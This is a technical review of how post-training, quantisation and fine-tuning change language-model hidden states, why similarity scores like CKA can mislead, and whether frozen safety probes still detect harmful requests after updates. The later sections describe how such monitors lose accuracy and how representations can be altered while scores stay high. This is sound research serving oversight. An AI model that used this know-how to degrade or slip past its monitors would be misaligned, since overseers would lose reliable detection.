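Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, reported large changes in hidden states after GRPO. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per hidden state, with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nabi recorded the hidden state at the last token of each of 400 reference prompts. Half were maths problems and half were factual questions, with roughly matched lengths.

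The average cosine between an input's old and new hidden states was 0.99 in layer 1 but only 0.49 in layer 28. Nabi also computed the direction that separates maths prompts from factual ones, by subtracting the average factual hidden state from the average maths one. Averaged over layers, the old and new directions had a cosine of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. The cosine was lowest around layer 15, at 0.17. Directions from linear probes had almost the same average cosine. A newly trained probe still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

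A shift could explain the low cosine in layer 28, but it can't explain why the separating direction changed, because a shift doesn't affect that direction. Some of the change in the hidden states must therefore come from a linear map or a remainder. Nabi's measurements don't show how much comes from each.

The study covers only one small model and one checkpoint, and Nabi doesn't know the details of the training. If the checkpoint went through any other training before GRPO, the measured effect of GRPO would include the effects of that training. A classifier given only the words of the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the direction may track vocabulary as much as reasoning.

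The directions also depend somewhat on how they are estimated. In the original model, the direction from averages and the direction from a probe had a mean cosine of only 0.85, falling to about 0.73 near layer 15. Some of the apparent turn could therefore be estimation error. Computing the direction twice in the unchanged model, from different halves of the prompts, would test this.

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that reinforcement learning caused almost no geometric change. They first trained base models on about 27 billion more tokens, with an emphasis on maths, code and science (mid-training), and then applied reinforcement learning. In three models and on three kinds of input, CKA between the versions before and after reinforcement learning was above 0.998. The effect of mid-training on CKA varied by model.

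They found a similar contrast in the weights. Mid-training changed more than 90 percent of the weights by at least 1 percent, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5 percent of them by that much. In the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3, the overall change from mid-training was about 580 times larger than the change from reinforcement learning.

The two studies could both be right, because CKA gives a perfect score to a rotation of any size. But it would be surprising if such tiny changes to the weights rotated the hidden states by 60 degrees. More likely, the training behind Nabi's checkpoint was much stronger, or included something else. Reinforcement learning runs vary too much for us to predict how far hidden states will move just from knowing that a model was trained this way.

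### Does reinforcement learning move them less than supervised fine-tuning?

A fair comparison of the two methods has to use the same starting model and the same problems. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base and a set of maths questions. They fine-tuned two versions on correct solutions from a larger model, one on solutions written in its long "thinking" mode and the other on solutions written without it. They trained a third version with GRPO, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

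Movement here is the change in the average hidden state along the two directions of greatest variance, averaged over layers. This measure mainly captures a shift in the hidden states as a whole. The last column gives the average score on four tests that need little reasoning, such as instruction following.

| Version | Movement on maths | Movement on other reasoning | Movement on non-reasoning tasks | Score on non-reasoning tasks |
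|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on thinking solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned on short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

GRPO moved the hidden states least on every kind of task and was the only method that improved the non-reasoning score. On non-reasoning tasks, training on thinking solutions moved the hidden states hardly any further than GRPO did, but the model's score fell by more than half. Training on short solutions moved them three times as far, and the score fell less. The size of the shift therefore does not reliably show how much a model has forgotten.

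*RL's Razor* supports the same ranking, though it measured outputs rather than hidden states. At similar accuracy on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had a much smaller KL divergence from the original model than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Nabi's results don't contradict this, because that study had no supervised model for comparison.

The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it can only make some of them more likely and others less likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to produce text that it might never have written. In the paper's experiments, the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task predicted how much the model forgot under either training method.

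Supervised fine-tuning can also cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning, as it did in a small experiment with digits in *RL's Razor*, where the correct labels were chosen to keep this divergence as low as possible. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning itself. The choice of training answers may therefore matter more than the algorithm, but these experiments measured forgetting, and it's a guess that hidden states would follow the same pattern.

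### Comparing one feature at a time

An overall score doesn't identify which concepts an update affected, so researchers compare individual features, which are entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Training a new autoencoder for each version makes this comparison less reliable, because autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features.

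One solution is to train the autoencoder on the old model and keep it fixed. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, did this with Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, rounding their weights to between 8 and 4 bits. For each feature, Duan correlated its activations on the same tokens before and after rounding. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. Those in between were "degraded". Perplexity, the usual test of a quantised model, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. These are the results for Gemma:

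| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of the features had degraded. When Duan repeated the perplexity test with more context, the 6-bit model also scored about 3.5 percent better than the original, even though only half its features were intact. A developer who checked perplexity alone would have accepted both models.

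Weak features were the least likely to survive. When Gemma's weights were rounded to 6 bits, 92 percent of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, but only 5 percent in the bottom quarter did. Deleting the smallest weights instead of rounding harmed largely the same features. This makes sense if both kinds of compression act like noise, which obscures weak signals first.

The survival percentages depend on the cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80 percent of features survived with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44 percent with a cut-off of 0.95. Duan also used simple rounding, whereas many deployed models use methods that keep the errors smaller. The original Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 with more context. Both are high for a model of its size, so the improvements may partly be an artifact of the test. The loss of features doesn't depend on the perplexity figures,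 but Duan didn't test whether that loss affects practical uses of the features, such as steering a model.

Another approach is to train one autoencoder on hidden states pooled from every version. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and twelve later checkpoints from 600 steps of GRPO training on maths. They describe the changes as small and gradual, but by the end of training the set of active features had changed by about 28 percent. The largest change in any feature's average activation was nearly five times greater in layer 27 than in layer 6.

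Features that fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting got stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem got weaker. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's hidden states, the share of answers that were both correct and inside the required tags rose from 5 to 19 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less in both cases when formatting was ignored, so the model had mostly learned to present answers it could already find. A longer run modestly improved reasoning.

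These results look milder than Nabi's, although both studies used GRPO on small Qwen models. One reason may be that Du and colleagues tracked average activations, so changes in opposite directions on different inputs would cancel. Their autoencoder also left about half the variance in the hidden states unexplained, and they would have missed any change in that half.

### Crosscoders

A fixed or pooled autoencoder gives each feature a single direction. If an update rotated the hidden states, old features would seem to fade and new ones to appear, even though the model still represented the same things. A crosscoder gets round this by learning one dictionary for both models, with two directions for every feature. For a given input, feature j has one activation fⱼ, a direction dⱼ in the old model and a direction d′ⱼ in the new one:

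x ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼ and y ≈ Σ fⱼd′ⱼ

A rotation changes the feature directions but not the feature activations. If feature j's direction is close to zero in the old model (dⱼ) but long in the new one (d′ⱼ), the feature appears to exist only in the new model. Researchers look for such features to learn what chat-tuning has added.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) finds that many of these apparently new features are artefacts. The original method keeps most features inactive by penalising the size of their activations and directions. The penalty can shrink dⱼ to zero even when the old model makes some use of the feature, which the paper calls complete shrinkage. A second artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the old model represents the concept but the crosscoder stores it under other entries. The paper describes pairs of "old-only" and "new-only" features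 that point in exactly the same direction.

The original method had labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. The paper's remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs. The features this version labelled as chat-specific showed very little of either problem.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Another method, which needs no dictionary, is to subtract the old hidden states from the new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as treating false facts about baking as true or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its parent on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the differences in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. Each average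 is the shift δ for that position, and CKA would discard it.

The shift revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. Minder and colleagues inserted the shift into a model's hidden state and looked at which words the model then predicted. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding a multiple of the shift to the hidden states during generation also produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. One model had acquired a preference for cats after being fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers. With the shift added, it mentioned cats when asked for a joke about a barista.

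They then asked an AI agent to work out what each model had been trained for. With these results and five prompts to the two models, the agent identified the general subject or aim of the training in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always making text about cakes more likely. To test this, they replaced the part of the new model's hidden states that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the old model. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

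Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even with only one ordinary document for every ten about the chosen subject. In some models, it also made the false facts harder to teach. Broad chat-tuning left little or no readable trace, so the method is likely to work much better on a model with one narrow quirk than on an ordinary new release.

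## How far can a similarity score be trusted?

Much of the evidence about updates to language models consists of CKA scores close to 1, such as the 0.998 that Runwal and colleagues report after reinforcement learning. A score this high doesn't prove that nothing important changed, because CKA gives some directions and some inputs far more weight than others, and its value for two unrelated representations can be well above zero.

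### Directions with large variance dominate

Suppose a layer holds two unrelated features. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and the network's decision depends only on the second. An update keeps the first feature and replaces the second with random noise of the same variance. With many reference inputs, the covariance between old and new states is 100 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so

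CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

The network can now only guess, and no new probe on this layer could do better. CKA hardly changes because it squares the variances, so a feature with a tenth of the spread gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. Other measures react more strongly to the same update:

| Measure | Value if nothing had changed | Value after the update |
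|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, unit norm | 0 | 0.02 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.91 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA after scaling both features to equal variance | 1 | 0.5 |

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) argues that a similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it doesn't react to other changes. Most of the paper's experiments used BERT, an early transformer language model.

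One test of sensitivity deletes the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, a new linear probe is trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The damage counts as detectable once a similarity measure rates the damaged layer as further from the original than the same layer of a BERT trained from a different random start is.

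| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (originally 80%, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not reflect the damage until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. *SliceGPT* does this kind of damage in practice when it compresses models by deleting the directions of least variance.

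Whether a change is detectable depends on the threshold, though. Two networks trained from different random starts differ a great deal, so a change must be large to exceed that difference. Even a small fall in CKA would be detectable against the old model's own run-to-run variation, but its size would still be a poor measure of how much information the layer had lost.

PWCCA did best on sensitivity but failed on specificity. It rated layer 7 of one BERT network as more similar to every other layer of that network than to layer 7 of a second BERT. CKA did better on specificity and could distinguish layer 7 of the second network from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starts mostly add noise to unimportant directions, and that CCA-based measures give those directions too much weight.

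They then checked how well each measure's distances tracked differences in performance across many networks. Averaged over the language tests, the rank correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. CKA did worse than Procrustes in the deletion test (0.75 against 0.86) but slightly better when the networks differed in random start and layer.

One test used 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Distances computed on the ordinary sentences correlated with differences in trick-sentence accuracy at 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes. So some of the variation between random seeds that a "specific" measure is supposed to ignore mattered. In harder tests, with other trick sentences or corrupted images,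 no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions. Reporting Procrustes distance alongside it is easy and partly corrects this. Partial whitening, from Williams and colleagues' shape metrics, also gives these directions more weight, though it can amplify noise. If the developer already knows which distinction matters, training a new probe for it will be more informative than any overall score.

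### A few inputs can dominate too

CKA compares tables of dot products between hidden states, and an input whose hidden state is a very long vector produces large entries in the table. If an update moves one such input far from the rest, the new table depends almost entirely on that input's position.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far the score can fall. They take a centred representation, move some of the inputs a distance c in one direction, and let c grow. CKA then approaches

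(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of the unmoved states‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) × √D_eff

where ρ is the share of inputs that stayed put. D_eff, the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and equals the full width if the variance is spread evenly.

For the four-point example from earlier, D_eff is 2. As input 1 moves further out, inputs 2, 3 and 4 stay in place with a mean of (−1/3, 0), so the limit is 3 × 1/9 × √2 ≈ 0.47. The limit is much lower with more inputs. If only one of n states moves, and it starts at a typical length, the formula simplifies to √D_eff/(n − 1), which is 0.005 for 1,000 inputs and 25 effective dimensions. The CKA score would then suggest that two representations were almost unrelated, although 999 of their 1,000 hidden states were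 identical.

A single input has to move a long way to lower CKA substantially. In this case, a rough calculation suggests that CKA would still be about 0.65 after the input moved 14 times the typical length of a hidden state. Moving a whole group of inputs lowers CKA over a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues generated two neighbouring clouds of 10,000 points each in 1,000 dimensions and moved one away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, even though the arrangement of points within each cloud had not changed.

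Such a move need not affect what the network does. If it is at right angles to the next layer's weights, that layer's output stays the same. It could also make classification easier by moving one class further from the decision boundary. Davari and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, fitted a linear classifier to its last hidden layer, and moved the hidden states of a subset of the images without crossing the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA dropped to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90 percent of both the old and the new states correctly. Similarly, an update that moved the hidden states of harmful requests further from those of harmless ones could lower CKA while making it easier for a monitor to tell them apart.

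They also trained a network to produce particular CKA scores while keeping its outputs close to the original's. Accuracy fell only from 85.9 percent to 85.4 or 85.5 percent, whether they made the similarity scores between all its layers high or low. They also produced networks whose layer-by-layer CKA scores, plotted as a grid, formed pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot. Training for high similarity between all the layers moved a subset of one class away from everything else, as the theorem would suggest.

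Davari and colleagues don't think such changes necessarily occur in most applications. They advise the most caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

High scores can also mislead. In the same study, the early layers of a trained network, an untrained network and a network trained on random labels had fairly high CKA with one another, but their image filters looked completely different, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

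Changing the measure doesn't necessarily solve the problem of outliers. The normalised Procrustes distance also gives a very long hidden state a very large weight. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), moving 2 percent of the inputs far enough drove CKA, CKNNA and a measure based on shared neighbours almost to zero. The paper recommends measures that depend only on the order of similarities, such as which of two inputs is closer to a third. The outliers' share of the data limits how much they can affect these measures. A simpler check is to recompute CKA without the few inputs with the longest hidden states and see whether the score changes much.

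### Unrelated representations don't score zero

Two sets of random numbers have nothing in common, but their CKA can still be high. For independent Gaussian features, with d numbers per hidden state in both representations and n inputs, it is about d/(n + d + 1):

| Number of inputs | 1,000 numbers per hidden state | 4,000 numbers per hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
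| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

This happens because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. With few inputs and many dimensions, each input's dot product with itself is far larger than its dot products with the others. The matrix of dot products is therefore nearly diagonal for both representations, and CKA scores them as similar.

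The table is close to a worst case for real hidden states because it assumes all directions have equal variance. When they don't, the effective dimension D_eff replaces d. With 1,000 inputs and 25 effective dimensions, the chance score would be only about 0.02.

The formula comes from earlier statistical work. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) applied it to comparisons between brains and networks. They compared two image networks with brain scans and magnetic recordings of people looking at the same pictures. They then shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, which should have destroyed any similarity. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for the scans and didn't fall at all for the magnetic recordings.

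Murphy and colleagues recommend debiased CKA, which leaves out each input's dot product with itself and adjusts the centring to match. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated data. In their experiments, the score was about zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired scans, but it showed no similarity in the magnetic recordings. A study relying on ordinary CKA could have reported a similarity that didn't exist.

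Work on language models has begun to use the correction too. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports debiased CKA in its main results because ordinary CKA can be inflated when there are many features and few samples. Shuffling the pairs is also a good way to check that the correction has worked. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), debiased CKA on shuffled pairs was at most 0.0005, with 25,000 inputs and 1,024 or 2,048 numbers per hidden state.

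The correction isn't exact, because CKA divides one estimate by others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a distance that omits the division. In comparisons of several monkeys and models, this distance ordered their relationships more accurately than CKA, especially when few neurons were recorded. Without the division, however, a change in the overall scale of the hidden states counts as a difference.

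Kang and colleagues show that sampling too few neurons causes the opposite error, making CKA and CCA underestimate the similarity of the full populations. In a small sample, the weaker principal components are mixtures of many components of the full population, so they no longer line up with their counterparts in the other system. Even a sample of neurons from one layer can have a low CKA with the whole layer. Kang and colleagues partly correct for this by assuming that the variances of the full population's components fall off as a power law. They estimate how much each component has been mixed, but can recover only the strongest ones.

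Researchers can record every number in a language model's hidden state, so this second error mainly affects studies of brains. It could also matter if a developer stored only a random selection of neurons to save space. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), correcting for the number of inputs still leaves some bias when the same sampled neurons appear on both sides of the comparison.

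### The score depends on the reference inputs

The two-feature example also shows how much the score depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose that half the reference inputs are computer code and half are prose. The first feature is 10 for code and −10 for prose, and the second is 1 for polite text and −1 for rude text. Replacing the second feature with noise gives a CKA of 0.9999, as before. But if the developer uses only the prose, the first feature is constant, so centring removes it and the CKA for the same update is 0. A varied set of inputs can therefore give a high score merely because both versions still distinguish code from prose.

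In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) calculated CKA for every pair among 64 image models on each of 23 datasets, then tested whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also the most similar on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The ranking of pairs was therefore fairly consistent across datasets, though the scores themselves often changed. Scores varied least for pairs with very high or very low average similarity and most for pairs in the middle.

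The consistency of similarities across datasets depended most on how the models were trained. Similarities were most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent when one model had learned from labelled images and the other from images with captions. Architecture mattered little. Patterns of similarity on pictures of aircraft and medical images often differed from those on other datasets.

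The relationship between CKA and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy. On ImageNet, which is large and varied, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues think varied pictures contain more contextual clues, so models can classify them correctly in more ways.

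These comparisons were between separate models, and two versions of one model will usually be more alike. It is still sensible to compute the score separately for each kind of input, including the kind the update was meant to affect.

### Which measure agrees best with behaviour?

If every measure has weaknesses, one might hope that some measure has fewer than the rest. Klabunde and colleagues looked for one with *ReSi*, the benchmark of 24 measures described earlier, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). These are the results for BERT models on film reviews, where 1 would be perfect in every row:

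| What a good measure should do | CKA | Procrustes | Neighbour overlap | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Track differences in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Separate models by how many training labels were scrambled | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Separate models by how far they could rely on a planted clue to the answer | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
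| Separate models by how much the training inputs were altered | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rate distant layers as less similar than adjacent ones | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

(The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The others are areas under a precision-recall curve, which measure how well the scores separate pairs from the same group from pairs in different groups.)

PWCCA ranked first on the layer-ordering test and last on all the others. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap was best for images, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half throughout, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

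CKA's scores for language in the table are modest, even though it ranked first. Its correlation with differences in accuracy was about zero, perhaps because BERT models that differ only in their random seed have very similar accuracy. None of the six tests compares a model with an updated version of itself, so the rankings are only indirect evidence about updates.

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) gives a more favourable account. It compares the behaviour of 19 image networks, trained and untrained, by their accuracy, which images each pair got wrong, and how they confused the classes. Linear CKA and Procrustes agreed best with behaviour. Linear predictivity, a popular measure in neuroscience of how well regression can predict one network's activity from another's, agreed only modestly.

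The studies probably got different results because they compared different kinds of networks. A trained network differs so much from an untrained one that a measure of broad geometry is almost certain to detect it. In the tests where every measure failed, the networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seeds. A routine update is closer to this second case.

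### What the rest of the network does

All these problems concern how well a score summarises X and Y, but even a perfect summary of one layer would leave out what happens after it. If an update changes only later layers, X and Y are identical and every measure gives a perfect score, even if the update flips the sign of the final weights and so reverses every yes-or-no answer.

Developers sometimes use similarity measures such as CKA, RSA or SVCCA to guess whether training on one task will help with another. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) proved that two tasks can have exactly the same hidden states and still change the final layer's weights in completely unrelated ways during fine-tuning. The result covers every representation-only measure, meaning any measure that depends only on the two sets of hidden states.

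The argument uses the final layer's gradient, which for one example is the hidden state multiplied by the error in the outputs. Suppose one task is to name the animal in a photograph and the other is to say whether the photograph was taken indoors, and each task has its own output units. The hidden states are the same, but the errors fall on different outputs, so the two gradients are always at right angles. A measure that compares only representations can't distinguish this pair of tasks from a task compared with itself.

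Sweeney also tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the prompts the same but changing the words the model had to give as labels, so the hidden states were identical for every task. Measures based on hidden states identified the best task to train on first 20 percent of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors did so 67 percent of the time. The theorem shows that such cases exist but not that they are common, and it applies only to the final layer. Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is uninformative in general.

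Networks can also differ in how tasks are divided among their neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 20 digit classifiers normally and 20 with an extra objective that made neurons specialise in particular digits. Both groups had an average CKA of 0.976 with the normal networks and about 98.5 percent accuracy. But the specialised networks used more separate pathways for each digit, and they recognised 28 percent of heavily blurred digits, compared with 32 percent for the normal networks. CKA ignores rotations, so it was unlikely to detect the difference in how the neurons were organised. The difference on blurred images matters more to users, but it was small and might have shown up in the CKA scores if the reference inputs had included blurred digits.

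Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, tested whether the size of a geometric change predicts its effect. The main experiments used E5, a model that turns texts into vectors so that a search engine can find the passages closest to a query. E5 was originally trained contrastively, learning to place matching texts close together and others further apart. Tonmoy fine-tuned it either contrastively or by having it fill in hidden words, and also tried adding random noise to its weights. The last two columns give the change in search quality, in points out of 100, on a general test and a medical one.

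| Update | CKA with original | Share of ten nearest neighbours kept | General search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, low-rank | 0.884 | 0.60 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 0.854 | 0.57 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise | 0.880 | 0.57 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia text | 0.820 | 0.48 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Hidden words, same text as contrastive | 0.807 | 0.43 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

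Tonmoy compares two objectives at similar amounts of drift, described as a fixed CKA of about 0.83, and reports that search quality stayed intact under one and fell about 10 points under the other. The two most harmful updates also had the lowest CKA, so ranking the updates by CKA would have identified them. But CKA didn't reflect the scale of the damage, since the loss at 0.820 was more than three times the loss at 0.854. Low-rank contrastive training and random noise make a cleaner comparison, because their CKA was almost equal and the noise did much more harm to medical search.

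The choice of reference inputs may be part of the explanation. They were all search queries, but search quality depends on where queries lie relative to passages. An update could shift queries relative to passages while leaving the queries' positions relative to each other mostly intact.

The larger change to BERT improved medical search more. Further training on BERT's original task, filling in hidden words, kept 84 percent of nearest neighbours and improved search by 1.2 points, while contrastive training kept only 32 percent and improved it by 16 points. Tonmoy concludes that geometric measures should serve as "change detectors" and that estimating the effect of a change requires other evidence, such as test data for the relevant task.

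### Does representational similarity guarantee functional similarity?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They use both terms in a special sense, which is why this seems to contradict most of the results above.

Under one definition, two representations are similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. They must then reveal equally much about any property that can be determined from the input, such as whether a request is harmful. An ideal decoder built for each representation would therefore do equally well at detecting that property. But equal performance on one task doesn't show that two representations are similar, because both can be equally good for detecting harmful requests while only one records what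 language a request is in.

The guarantee requires the two representations to carry exactly the same information, which a high CKA doesn't establish. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, CKA was 0.9999 but the new layer had lost the second feature completely, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also covers only what a newly trained decoder could extract. A frozen probe or a network's existing later layers can fail even when no information has been lost, as the old probe did after the quarter turn.

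Real readers aren't ideal either, so Almudévar and Ortega also give a version for readers of limited power. Usable information is how much the best reader of a permitted kind can reduce its prediction error (cross-entropy) by using the hidden state. Whether two representations count as similar then depends on which kinds of reader are permitted.

Two layers can be equivalent for a small neural network but not for a linear probe. Suppose an old layer stores two yes-or-no facts about each input, p and q, as separate numbers, and the updated layer stores p and whether p and q differ. A small neural network could work out q from either layer. A linear probe can read q only from the old layer, because reading it from the new one would require solving XOR.

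Tonmoy found that linear probes trained on small samples with fixed settings could differ in accuracy by up to 28.5 points on identical hidden states. A developer who trains a new probe after an update and sees lower accuracy might therefore blame the model when the probe had too little data. Training on all the available examples and choosing the strength of the weight penalty by cross-validation avoids most of this error.

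## Do probes and monitors trained before an update still work after it?

The most direct way to test whether a probe still works after an update is to freeze the probe, update the model, and measure the probe's performance again on the same prompts.

A probe's performance can mean whether it still scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, or how well it separates them at a given threshold. The usual measure of the first, ranking, is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. Operators of a monitor in use also care about the share of harmless prompts that score above its threshold (the false-alarm rate) and the share of harmful prompts that do (the detection rate).

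### Ranking after quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan tested whether linear probes still ranked examples correctly after updates to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes had four monitoring tasks, which were to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse (rather than harmless ones that sound dangerous). Each probe read one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of it on different subsets of the data. With up to twelve updates per model, this gave 2,520 cases. In every case, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure.

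| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation that corrects for rounding errors in the weights | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and hidden states | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the original weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
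| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7 percent of the quantisation cases count as big drops, compared with more than 35 percent of the cases for each kind of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging a LoRA correction into the weights made almost no difference, and nearly the same probes failed either way, so the cause must be the change in weights, not how the developer serves the model.

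The information usually survived the update. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and it recovered a median of 98 percent of the AUROC that the frozen probe had lost. These were therefore mostly failures of reader stability, which a developer can fix by training a new probe.

Bakker and Louizos found the same split in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Quantisation alone cost their standard probes between 0.002 and 0.036 of AUROC, and fine-tuning on refusals cost between 0.048 and 0.098. (Monitors that describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of examples, across several layers at once, lost less.)

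Bakker and Louizos's results also cast doubt on Duan's conclusion that fine-tuning is riskier on top of a quantised model. Duan's QLoRA figures come from a single safety fine-tune, while the LoRA figures are averages over three fine-tunes, one of them for general instructions. Bakker and Louizos used the same refusal data for both methods, and QLoRA wasn't consistently worse. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the drop was 0.048 to 0.058 with QLoRA and 0.051 to 0.081 with LoRA. The extra damage in Duan's study may have come from the training data.

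### Why some monitors fail more often

Of Duan's four monitors, the one for personal information had big drops most often, in 57 percent of cases across all updates, compared with 36 percent for harmfulness, 21 percent for high stakes and 8 percent for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information depends on fine details of the text, which a model may represent in low-variance directions that are easy to disturb. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the monitor lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC under each of three different fine-tunes in a follow-up experiment.

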